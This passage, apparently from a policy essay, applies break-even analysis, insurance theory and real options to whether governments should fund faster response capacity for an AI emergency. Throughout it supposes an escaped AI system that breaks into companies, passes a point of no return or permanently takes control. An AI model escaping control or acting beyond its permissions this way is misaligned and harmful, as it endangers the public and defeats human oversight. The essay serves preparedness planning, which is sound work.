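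Records of computer break-ins give some idea of how such times vary. Farhang and Grossklags found 150 cases of hacking or malware in a public database of breaches that had an exact time from break-in to discovery. The times ranged from ten hours to six years, and about 23% of the victims found the breach within 20 days. Over the same range, a log-uniform distribution would put 45% of cases within 20 days, and a uniform distribution would put 1% there.

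The real distribution was therefore between the two, at least at that point. But these figures measure the time until discovery, while the window runs from discovery to the point of no return. The nearest equivalent in the database is the time an intruder took to get data out, and only five cases have an exact figure, ranging from two days to two months. If so little is known about ordinary hacking, a government can't expect to know the distribution for AI systems that don't exist yet.

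It can still use the 2.5% figure, which doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. With the other inputs as given, the package pays for itself if at least one window in forty closes between day 20 and day 30. Experts who couldn't estimate the whole distribution might still be able to judge whether the share is that high.

### When damage grows while people wait

In the model so far, the outcome is all or nothing. An escaped AI system might instead do harm that grows until people stop it, which they can do at any time. For example, it might break into more and more companies without ever reaching a point of no return.

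Suppose the damage grows at a steady rate, doubling every *T* days. A response that takes effect *d* days sooner cuts the total by this fraction:

1 − 2^(−*d*/*T*)

Responding a week sooner prevents half the damage if the damage doubles every seven days, but only about 8% if it doubles every 60. The fraction doesn't depend on how long the response originally took.

When damage grows exponentially, each day cut from the response saves more money for a slow responder than for a fast one, which is the reverse of the log-uniform result. If damage stands at $1 billion when the warning arrives and doubles every week, it reaches about $7.2 billion by day 20 and $19.5 billion by day 30, so the package saves about $12 billion by cutting the response from 30 days to 20. Cutting a three-day response to two would save only about $130 million, because the damage has had little time to grow.

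Epidemics behave in roughly this way. The United Kingdom locked down in response to Covid-19 on March 23, 2020. Heather Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the country's response, concluded in *Module 2 Report* (2025) that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The formula gives the same reduction with a doubling time of about 7.4 days.

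That doubling time is only a conversion, not an estimate of how fast the virus spread. The 48% comes from modelling done in 2021 and covers deaths up to July 1, 2020. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry did not find that an earlier lockdown would have lowered the toll of the whole pandemic. People who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the winter.

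Growth can also be much slower. Hallett reports that when Northern Ireland let its restrictions lapse for a week later in 2020, cases rose by 25%. If the lapse caused that rise, keeping the restrictions that week would have left cases 20% lower.

Acting sooner may also allow a gentler response. Hallett found that if the milder restrictions of March 16 had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter and conceivably unnecessary. Similarly, isolating a few machines in the first days of an AI emergency could avoid the need to shut down whole networks later. Acting sooner would then reduce the exercise cost as well as the damage.

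A government can add this benefit to the first one because growing damage matters even when the window is long enough for the slower response, as it is in about 35% of emergencies in the baseline example. If damage starts at $1 billion and doubles weekly, saving ten days would add less than $2 million a year to the package's value, which is trivial compared with $159 million. If the damage would have reached $1 trillion by day 30, saving ten days would add about $89 million a year. Growing damage therefore changes the decision only if an AI system can do enormous harm while people can still stop it.

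### If nobody knows the chance of an emergency

The weakest input is *p*, and some critics think it is too weak to use at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are guesses, because there are no comparable events and no reliable theory to base them on. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a car crash from earlier crashes, and astronomers can estimate that of an asteroid strike from physics and thousands of smaller impacts.

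The guesses also differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022 in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. The more worried experts gave estimates at least 100 times higher than those of the less worried forecasters. The disagreement remains, although AI has advanced a great deal since then.

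Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people check who has predicted AI progress well, and that forecasts can complement other tools such as scenario planning. A good track record is a reason to trust some forecasters over others on questions that time will settle, but it helps less with rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that, by a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart. In the example, the package breaks even in 18 hours if the probability is 1% but is a waste of money if it is 0.01%, so a forecaster's track record can't settle whether to buy it.

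Wyss (2022), of Sandia, similarly argues that in physical security, people can calculate risk from a probability of attack, but the result is unlikely to help them manage the risk. Part of the difficulty is that attackers consider what they could achieve when deciding whether to attack. The probability of an attack therefore depends on the defences, and it is a mistake to multiply the two as if they were independent. The same would apply to an AI system that a credible response could deter.

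These objections are reasons not to quote $159 million as a measured value. They apply less to break-even analysis, which calculates how large an unknown quantity would have to be for an action to be worthwhile. The US government's budget office recommends break-even analysis when agencies can't put a value on important benefits, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). The Department of Homeland Security has used it for security rules, whose benefits depend on poorly understood probabilities.

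In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) applied break-even analysis to a rule on the documents that travellers need at American land borders. They took an insurance model's estimate of expected losses from terrorism, $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, and calculated that the rule would have to reduce those losses by 7% to 13% to cover its cost. If expected losses were half as large, the rule would have to reduce them by 14% to 26%. Officials could then discuss whether checking documents was likely to reduce losses by that much, which is easier than discussing the probability of an attack.

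The package that saves ten days breaks even when *p*, the annual chance of an emergency, is about 0.063%, or one in 1,600. Advisers who put that chance at 1% and 0.1% should therefore both be willing to pay $100 million for the package, and one who puts it at 0.01% should refuse. The government still has to judge whether *p* is above 0.063%, but it doesn't need a more exact estimate to decide on the purchase.

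Some choices don't depend on *p*. If the government has decided to spend $100 million on responding faster, and must choose between a standby team and new legal powers, *p* and *L* multiply the value of both options and cancel out. The government only needs to know which option is more likely to bring the response in before the window closes, allowing for differences in *q* and *a*. The same is true if it compares a faster response with barriers that make the window longer. But *p* does matter if the alternative is to spend the money on hospitals.

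In *Breaking Bad*, Farber (2014) doubts that break-even analysis helps as much as its supporters believe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends it most strongly where agencies can at least put an upper or lower bound on the benefits. Farber replies that an agency that can't estimate a risk may be no better at bounding it. He adds that officials tend to dismiss unlikely disasters, such as terrorists using airliners as weapons or a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown.

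Farber also warns against asking only whether a risk is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Officials should compare the break-even point with their average estimate of the risk, weighted by how likely they think each possibility is. Suppose they are 90% confident that the yearly chance of an AI emergency is 0.01% and think there is a 10% chance that it is 1%. Their average estimate is 0.109%, which is above the required 0.063% and makes the package worth about $174 million a year, even though that average comes almost entirely from a possibility they consider unlikely. If they asked only whether the yearly chance was more likely than not to exceed 0.063%, they would probably turn the package down.

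That relies heavily on the 10%, which may itself be a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing public policy on it. Their objection is strongest where a policy restricts people's freedom or burdens particular groups, since those people are owed an explanation they could reasonably accept. A standby team paid for from general taxes imposes little on anyone until it is called out, but supporters of a legal power to shut down private data centres would need better grounds than an average of guesses.

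A government that settled on a value for *p* would still have to find out how many days the package saves. LaTourrette and Willis stress that a break-even figure shows only what a measure needs to achieve. At 0.1% a year, the package must save 6.7 days to break even. The government could test whether it does by timing one exercise with the package and one without.

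## What insurance reasoning adds

The estimate that the example package is worth $159 million a year assumes that one loss of $10 trillion is no worse than ten thousand separate losses of $1 billion. But homeowners buy insurance even though they will probably pay more in premiums than they get back, because they prefer a small certain cost to a small chance of ruin. A government might reasonably have the same preference about an AI emergency and pay more for a faster response than its expected benefit.

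### Paying more than the fair premium

The fair premium for a risk is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. On average, an insurer that charged only this would pay out everything it took in, so real premiums are higher. People still buy insurance because a dollar matters more to them when they have less money.

Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts wealth into a measure of wellbeing. With logarithmic utility, a common choice, losing half of one's wealth does the same harm to a rich person as to a poor one. Suppose someone has wealth of 100 and a 1% chance of losing 50, so the fair premium is 0.5. The most this person should pay to remove the risk is the amount *x* that leaves them as well off, on average, as keeping it:

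ln(100 − *x*) = 0.99 × ln(100) + 0.01 × ln(50)

This gives about 0.69. If the possible loss is 90 instead of 50, the fair premium is 0.9, but removing the risk is worth about 2.28. The amount worth paying more than triples even though the loss less than doubles, because the person would be left with 10 instead of 50.

Logarithmic utility implies fairly mild risk aversion. Its coefficient of relative risk aversion, the usual measure, is 1, compared with 0 for someone who cares only about average outcomes. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, note that research in finance and macroeconomics generally uses values of 2 to 5. The table shows the most that a person with wealth of 100 should pay to remove a 1% chance of each loss.

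| Possible loss | Fair premium | Coefficient 1 (logarithmic) | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.124 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 2.23 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 2.28 | 8.26 | 55.0 |

The example's $10 trillion loss is less than a tenth of the world's yearly output. If the whole world shared it, the top row would apply, and risk aversion would raise the package's value from $159 million to at most about $197 million. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty about *p*, the yearly chance of an emergency.

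Risk aversion matters far more when the loss takes nearly everything, but how much more depends almost entirely on the coefficient of risk aversion. A high coefficient can imply giving up 55% of one's wealth to remove a 1% chance of losing 90%, which few people would do. Logarithmic utility implies that a person who could lose all 100 should pay almost everything to remove even a one-in-a-billion chance of that loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. These formulas are therefore a poor guide to total ruin, though they are reasonable for severe losses.

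### Making a loss smaller or less likely

People can also reduce a risk themselves. In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to do this. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller, as sprinklers do in a fire, and self-protection makes it less likely, as safer wiring does. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to whole countries.

A standby team can provide self-insurance or self-protection. If an AI system does growing damage until people stop it, a faster team makes the loss smaller, which is self-insurance. In the all-or-nothing model, a faster team is self-protection, even though it acts after the emergency has begun, because it makes the system less likely to become unstoppable but doesn't reduce the loss if it does. The same is true of legal powers and contracts that speed up the response. Food stocks and backup generators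 are self-insurance against the harm of a deliberate shutdown. They also provide some self-protection if having them makes officials less hesitant to order a shutdown.

The distinction matters because more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance but not necessarily more on self-protection, as Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*. To see why, suppose the person with wealth of 100 and a 1% chance of losing 90 can choose between a measure that halves the loss to 45 and one that halves the chance to 0.5%. Both cut the expected loss by 0.45.

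| Coefficient of risk aversion | Most worth paying to halve the loss | Most worth paying to halve the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 42.9 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 45.0 | 0.74 |

A person who has 100 and could lose 90 might pay to halve either the loss or its probability. Halving the loss leaves 55 in the worst case, minus the price of the measure, while halving the probability leaves only 10, minus the price. A very risk-averse person cares mostly about the worst case, and every unit spent on reducing the probability, known as self-protection, makes that case worse.

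This reversal is less likely when the loss is rare. Hofmann's *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving* found that, among people who can also save, the more risk-averse choose more self-protection only if the probability of loss is small enough. In the example, if the chance of losing 90 is 0.1% instead of 1%, halving it is worth more to the more risk-averse person. It is worth 1.90 to someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 4 and 0.43 to someone with a coefficient of 2.

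An AI catastrophe is probably rare enough for risk aversion to favour a faster response, at least when the response costs as little as $100 million. A government that survived the catastrophe would hardly notice the expense. But if two response packages have the same expected benefit, a risk-averse government should prefer the one that makes the worst case less severe, and few response measures do that. For example, generators that keep hospitals open during a shutdown may be useless once an AI system has permanently taken control.

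### Where the analogy with insurance fails

A fire insurer pays out when the house burns down, which is when the owner most needs money. Standby capacity provides no such payout, so if the response fails, the government loses what it spent on the team as well as whatever the AI system has destroyed.

Even if insurance paid out, the money might be of little use. Cook and Graham observe that Ehrlich and Becker's theory deals with goods that markets can value, and that goods with no perfect substitute need a separate theory. Money can rebuild a house, but it can't bring back the dead or restore people's control over their future. It can therefore be rational to spend heavily on protecting something without insuring it.

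Insurance also works by pooling. Most policyholders have no fire in a given year, and their premiums pay for the few who do. A worldwide loss of control would strike everyone at once, including insurers and the companies that insure them, leaving nobody unharmed to pay. A country facing such a risk has no market premium to check its calculations against. According to *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, even the meaning of "fair pricing" becomes unclear when no market insurance is available. A smaller emergency confined to one country might still be insurable.

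Finally, the capacity may not work. Courbage (2017) notes in *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks* that when a preventive measure can fail, its possible failure is an additional risk. The formula for the package allows for this by multiplying by availability, which is 80% in the example. For a risk-averse buyer, that correction can be much too small. Removing a 1% chance of losing 90 is worth 55 to someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 4 if the measure always works. If it works 80% of the time, multiplying gives 44, but the true value is about 4.1. A buyer who paid 44 and still lost 90 would be bankrupt.

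With logarithmic utility the penalty is slight (1.79 instead of 1.82) and hardly affects a package that costs $100 million. It would matter for a measure that cost several percent of national income, such as rebuilding the electricity grid so that officials could safely shut down parts of it. A government should want strong evidence that such an expensive measure would work.

The example package also leaves most of the risk in place. In the baseline, the old 30-day response arrives in time in about 35% of emergencies and works in half of those. The package prevents catastrophe in another 1.6% of emergencies, which cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by about a fiftieth, from 0.082% to 0.081%.

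### How large the loss could be

The $10 trillion loss is an invented figure, but governments have an established way to check whether it is reasonable. They put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, using surveys or the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, an amount called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with figures updated since) puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

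At $14.2 million per life, $10 trillion corresponds to about 700,000 American deaths. That is fewer than the country's 1.2 million confirmed deaths from Covid-19, so $10 trillion is a low estimate of the loss from an AI system that nobody can stop. If all 330 million people in the United States died, the loss would be $4.7 quadrillion. The package would then break even at a yearly emergency chance of one in 750,000, instead of one in 1,600.

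That calculation extrapolates a long way. People's choices show how much they would pay to avoid slightly riskier work, but that is weak evidence of how much a whole country would pay to avoid extinction. The country also could not pay $4.7 quadrillion, which is about 150 times its yearly output. The figure makes sense only when multiplied by a very small change in risk.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They combine published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of about 1.85% over ten years. They propose measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume these would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

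Since at least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, the measures would save 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the government's range at the time, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit comes later than the cost, they discount it at 7% a year for ten years, which reduces it to $646 billion. With assumptions they consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

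Their figures are better evidence for a large *L* than for any particular response measure. The 0.1 points is a judgement. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Most of the money would also go to biological defences. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance, but don't estimate the value of stopping an escaped system sooner.

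In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much of its income a country should give up for a decade to lower a one-time risk of extinction from AI. The country should keep spending until another dollar would be worth no more in reduced risk than in ordinary consumption. In his baseline case, he assumes that a life is worth $10 million, that the risk is 1%, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion, lowering the risk to 0.75%.

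With these assumptions, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across ten million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averages 8.1%, although in a third of them it is zero because the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it. These estimates don't count future generations. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones favours spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

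The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with simpler arithmetic. Over ten years, spending at that rate adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. Under Jones's assumptions, it would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%, and at $10 million per life that reduction is worth only $33,000 per person. The model appears to count ten years of spending as one year's when comparing it with the value of a life, which is measured in years of consumption. If so, the baseline supports no spending, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of risk reduction.

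Jones's starting point still holds, because eliminating a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person. Whether spending is worthwhile depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and the estimate for the example package is extremely optimistic compared with Jones's. The package is assumed to cost $1 billion over ten years and lower the chance of catastrophe by about one in 6,300. On Jones's assumptions, the first $1 billion would lower it by about one in nine million. A few well-chosen measures could be far more effective than average, but supporters of the package would have to explain why it would be more than a thousand times as effective.

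### Whether an enormous loss justifies any measure

Even if *L* could be in the quadrillions, that wouldn't justify a government buying every measure that might help. A measure that never changes the outcome doesn't reduce the expected loss, however large *L* is, and a large *L* magnifies any harm a measure does. If new shutdown powers made a catastrophe slightly more likely, perhaps because someone could misuse them, that increase in probability would also be multiplied by *L*.

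Shulman and Thornley make a related objection to arguments that count everyone who might live in the future. They say such arguments would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters in a democracy would reject those sacrifices. They prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis partly because it is based on what people are willing to pay, so the policies it justifies rarely cost much more than that.

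They also show that safety measures reduce one another's value. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other lowers it by only another 0.25. Likewise, if better training methods halved the chance of an AI emergency, the package would be worth about $80 million instead of $159 million and would no longer cover its cost.

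Martin and Pindyck found a further problem when society faces several catastrophes and preventing each one is expensive. In their example, two disasters are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. With a coefficient of 2, society should be willing to give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either one, but only 60% to prevent both, because a further sacrifice hurts more when people have already given up a large share of their income. If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society does best by preventing only one.

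Their general rule is that benefits add while costs multiply. Society should choose the set of projects that makes this ratio as large as possible:

(1 + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + …) / [(1 + *K*₁) × (1 + *K*₂) × …]

Here *K* is the proportional loss of utility from paying for a project, and *B* is the loss from paying the most the project would be worth on its own. The rule applies when the coefficient is above 1. With logarithmic utility, the usual test still works, and society should prevent every catastrophe whose prevention is worth more than it costs.

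Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to rough estimates for seven dangers: a major virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They assumed that preventing each would permanently cost between 1% and 4% of consumption. All seven pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but with a coefficient of 2, society should still not prevent climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With a coefficient of 4, it should prevent climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

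At $100 million a year, the package is far too small to affect national consumption noticeably, so buying it wouldn't change whether other projects are worthwhile. But large commitments elsewhere would raise the ratio of benefit to cost that the package needs. Under Martin and Pindyck's rule, a small additional project is worthwhile only if that ratio exceeds 1 plus the total *B* of everything society already prevents. The required ratio would be about 1.45 if society prevented the five dangers chosen with a coefficient of 2, and about 4.8 if it prevented the four chosen with a coefficient of 4.

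The package's ratio is 1.59, or nearly 2 after adding the 24% for greater risk aversion from the first table. As a rough comparison, the package would meet the lower standard but not the higher one. Governments don't spend several percent of national income on each of these dangers, so the standard today is probably closer to 1.

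## Build now, wait, or pay to be able to build quickly

In the calculations so far, the government could either buy a faster response or go without one. It could also wait until it knows more about how quickly AI is advancing, or spend a little now so that it can build the rest quickly later. Economists use the theory of real options to compare choices like these.

A financial option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a price agreed today, without having to buy it. A real option gives the same kind of right over a project. A government that pays for the designs and permits for an emergency control centre can build the centre quickly if the danger grows. If AI progress stalls, the government loses only what it paid for them.

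### Why uncertainty usually favours waiting

The theory grew partly out of arguments about wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article that year, studied choices that people can't undo, such as developing unspoilt land. Owners who leave the land alone this year can still develop it next year, when they may know more about what each use is worth, but they lose that choice if they develop it now.

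Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to two periods:

Value of developing now = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)]

Value of waiting = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}]

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits in the first and second periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. θ is what the owners learn before the second period, and E is the average over everything they might learn. Only the second line contains a maximum, because only owners who waited can still pick the better use.

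An analyst who forgets about learning would pick the use that looks better on average today. The gain from choosing after the news arrives is the option value:

Option value = E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}

This value is never negative, since people who choose with more information do at least as well on average. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left it out. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, so it applies even to a government that cares only about average outcomes.

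Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the same point about business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In their simplest case, a factory costs $1,000 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and the interest rate is 10%. From next year the price will permanently be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. Building now brings in an average of $1,100 in present value, for a profit of $100. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price rises, and would then make $650. Since that has a 50% chance of happening and is a year away, waiting is worth about $295 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now is profitable.

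More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If next year's price will be either $190 or $10, the average is unchanged and building now is still worth $100, but waiting is worth about $495. A firm that waits gains more if the price rises further, and loses nothing if it falls further because it can choose not to build.

Fisher showed that the wilderness and factory models are mathematically the same, and that waiting has value only if people learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. The OECD lists similar conditions in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. It counts spending on equipment that has only one specific use as irreversible, and much emergency equipment is like that.

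A government that waits to build the capacity to respond to an AI emergency may no longer be able to act when it needs to. Waiting avoids spending unrecoverable money on capacity that may prove unnecessary, but it risks permanently losing the chance to stop an AI system. The evidence the government is waiting for may also come too late to use, because the clearest evidence of a fast takeoff would be the takeoff itself.

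### When building takes time

The widget firm can start selling as soon as it decides to build. Real projects take longer, but Delaney (2022) points out in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* that most models of irreversible investment ignore the delay between paying for a project and using it. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange added this delay to a standard model in 1996. A firm that waits for a boom before it starts building will miss the beginning of the boom, and it will miss more if construction takes longer.

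A long lag between investing and being able to use the investment can reverse the usual advice to wait when the future is uncertain. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked the 1996 model and found that uncertainty discourages investment when the lag is short. When the lag is long enough, rising uncertainty encourages investment up to a certain level and discourages it beyond that. The longer the lag, the wider the range over which rising uncertainty encourages investment.

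*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) tests the idea on a company like an electric utility, which is a better comparison for emergency preparedness than an ordinary factory. The utility must decide when to build and how much. It can't raise its price to hold down demand, and it pays a penalty for each unit of demand it fails to meet and a smaller running cost for idle capacity. Uncertainty made the utility postpone construction when plants took one year to build. When they took eight years, uncertainty hardly mattered, and for plausible inputs it made the utility build slightly sooner.

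The effect in that model is small, so it only weakly supports rushing to build. But a utility that builds too late faces a temporary shortage, whereas a government that finishes its emergency capacity too late to use it gets no benefit. Build time should therefore matter more for AI emergencies than for power stations.

### The three choices in numbers

Suppose a capacity costs $1 billion to build and is worth $4 billion if the government turns out to need it, which has a 40% chance. These inputs are illustrative, and the example ignores discounting. Building now is worth:

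0.4 × $4 billion − $1 billion = $0.6 billion

If the government waits, it spends nothing unless a warning comes. Let *s* be the chance that the warning leaves enough time to build. Waiting is then worth:

0.4 × *s* × ($4 billion − $1 billion) = $1.2 billion × *s*

Waiting beats building now only if *s* is more than 50%. If *s* is 30%, waiting is worth $0.36 billion. The government saves $1 billion in the 60% of cases where it never needs the capacity, but in the other 40% it usually lacks the capacity when it is needed.

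It could instead spend $0.1 billion of the cost now on designs, contracts and legal authority, and leave the other $0.9 billion until a warning comes. If this raises *s* to 70%, the staged plan is worth:

0.4 × 0.7 × ($4 billion − $0.9 billion) − $0.1 billion ≈ $0.77 billion

| Choice | Spent if the need never arises | Chance of being ready if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $1 billion | 100% | $0.60 billion |
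| Wait | Nothing | 30% | $0.36 billion |
| Pay $0.1 billion now, build the rest on warning | $0.1 billion | 70% | $0.77 billion |

Staging is the best option here because a tenth of the money is assumed to remove more than half of the risk of being too late. Officials should test that assumption before relying on the result. To beat building now, the $0.1 billion has to raise *s* to at least 56%. If it raises *s* only to 37%, the government does no better than by waiting.

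Many large projects allow this kind of staging. In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck study projects that earn nothing until they are complete, but whose owners can speed up or slow down spending as news arrives. They argue that ordinary project appraisal is a poor guide for these projects because it treats the schedule of spending as fixed.

The best choice also depends on how likely the government is to need the capacity and how much the capacity is worth. With the other inputs unchanged, the government should wait if the chance of needing it is below about 8%, stage if it is between 8% and 49%, and build now if it is higher. At a 40% chance, building now becomes better than staging once the capacity is worth more than $5.4 billion, because the staged plan leaves the government unready in 30% of the cases where it needs to act.

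A 40% chance is far higher than the 0.1% a year used for the $100 million package. On the earlier figures, that package costs $1 billion over ten years, the chance of an emergency in that time is about 1%, and the package is worth about $159 billion on average if one happens. With *s* at 30% and 70% as before, building now is worth $0.59 billion, waiting $0.47 billion and staging about $1 billion. The three options rank in the same order as before, so the ranking does not depend on the need being common.

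It depends much more on which warning the government waits for. If it waits for the first usable warning of an emergency, and windows follow the log-uniform distribution from one hour to three years, a project that takes 52 days to build has a 30% chance of being finished in time. To raise that chance to 70%, the government would have to cut the build time to 21 hours, which no set of designs and contracts is likely to achieve for a $1 billion project.

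The staged plan therefore makes sense mainly if the government starts building in response to earlier evidence, such as AI taking over the work of AI researchers. In the invented timeline of a year-long takeoff, AI took over that work 240 days before the first usable warning. Acting on such evidence would mean spending $0.9 billion before anyone knew of an AI system out of control, and officials would need to agree in advance that the evidence is enough.

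Even 240 days may be too short to build some capacities. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for transformative AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. They expect that if governments wait to start until the risks are unmistakable, the time for a proportionate response will have mostly passed. They recommend building government capacity now while holding back on rules that would restrict AI companies.

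Their reasons for holding back are similar to Arrow and Fisher's. Governments predict technology badly, and rules are hard to change. The United States passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. An emergency capacity can also become obsolete if its designers prepare for the wrong kind of AI system. That is one reason to build the general parts first, such as trained staff and secure communications.

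Winter and Bullock go further, arguing that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. The example partly supports this, because very large stakes favour building now over building in stages. But it doesn't support ignoring price, because money spent on a capacity that can't be ready in time might have bought one that could.

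### When to renew, expand or drop a capacity

Designs go out of date, contracts expire and trained people leave, so a government that has paid for the staged plan must keep paying to maintain it. Each year it can renew the plan, build the rest, or drop it, and what it has already spent shouldn't affect the choice.

If the need arises, the staged plan gives a 70% chance of gaining $3.1 billion, while an unprepared government would have a 30% chance of gaining $3 billion. The difference is worth $1.27 billion on average. If upkeep costs $20 million a year, the plan is worth renewing as long as the chance of needing it that year is above about 1.6%. If that chance is 4%, the $20 million would return about $51 million on average.

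Evidence about takeoff speed can change the decision even if the danger looks as likely as before. Suppose new evidence shows that takeoff will be slow and warnings will come early, so that an unprepared government would be ready in time in 90% of cases and a prepared one in 95%. Preparation is then worth only $245 million if the need arises. With a 4% chance of that each year, the expected benefit is about $10 million a year, which is less than the upkeep, so the government should drop the plan and rely on being able to build later.

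Evidence of a faster takeoff strengthens the case for building now. Once the designs exist, building the rest costs $0.9 billion. If the chance of need is 40%, the government should build immediately if its chance of finishing after a warning falls below about 56%. It should also build immediately if its chance of finishing stays at 70% but the chance of need rises above 49%. The example assumes that a government that builds now always finishes in time. Even that may be false if takeoff is already under way, and the remaining money would then be better spent on something quicker.

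In Bar-Ilan and colleagues' model, the decision to build more depends on the total of finished and unfinished capacity, because a new project can't start work before the unfinished ones are complete. A government that counts only the teams it has today would order too many. But it can't treat teams still in training as equal to finished ones for every purpose, because the window might close before they are ready.

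Dropping a capacity is also partly irreversible, which is a reason to be slow about it. Suppose the chance of needing the plan in a given year falls to 1%. Renewing it then costs $20 million a year for about $13 million of benefit, a loss of $7 million. But restoring the plan after dropping it would cost another $100 million. If there is a one-in-five chance that next year's evidence will make the government want it back, dropping it has an expected cost of $20 million, and the government should keep it for now. If the chance is only one in twenty, the expected cost is $5 million, which is less than the $7 million loss from renewing, and the government should drop it.

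Winter and Bullock say preparation should end in two circumstances. If AI progress levels off and transformative systems are clearly not coming soon, most preparation becomes redundant. If dire risks are already appearing, governments have to act because preparation is no longer enough.

Officials may recognize the second case too late. Winter and Bullock recall that in early 2020 epidemiologists dismissed Covid-19 as less common than flu, and that the International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off. A government could guard against this by writing down in advance which evidence will make it expand or drop a capacity. It would then have to explain any failure to act when that evidence arrived.

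### How the cost of using a capacity lowers its value

The example has so far assumed that using the capacity does no harm. Suppose instead that it does $1.5 billion of damage each time, perhaps because it shuts down networks that businesses and hospitals rely on. The staged plan is then worth:

0.4 × 0.7 × ($4 billion − $1.5 billion − $0.9 billion) − $0.1 billion ≈ $0.35 billion

This exercise cost reduces the plan's value by more than half, even if leaders always use the capacity when they should, which they probably won't. Using it causes $1.5 billion of damage for certain but brings the $4 billion benefit only if the danger is real, so leaders should act only if that is at least 37.5% likely. With an exercise cost of $0.4 billion, 10% would be enough. Gathering the extra evidence takes time, so a high exercise cost also delays the response.

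If leaders hesitate so much that they use a finished capacity in only half the cases where they should, the calculation becomes:

0.4 × 0.7 × (0.5 × $2.5 billion − $0.9 billion) − $0.1 billion ≈ −$0.002 billion

The plan now has a slightly negative value, because the government has paid for designs, contracts and construction but half the time is unwilling to use what it built. False alarms would lower the value further, since each one that leaders act on costs $1.5 billion and prevents nothing.

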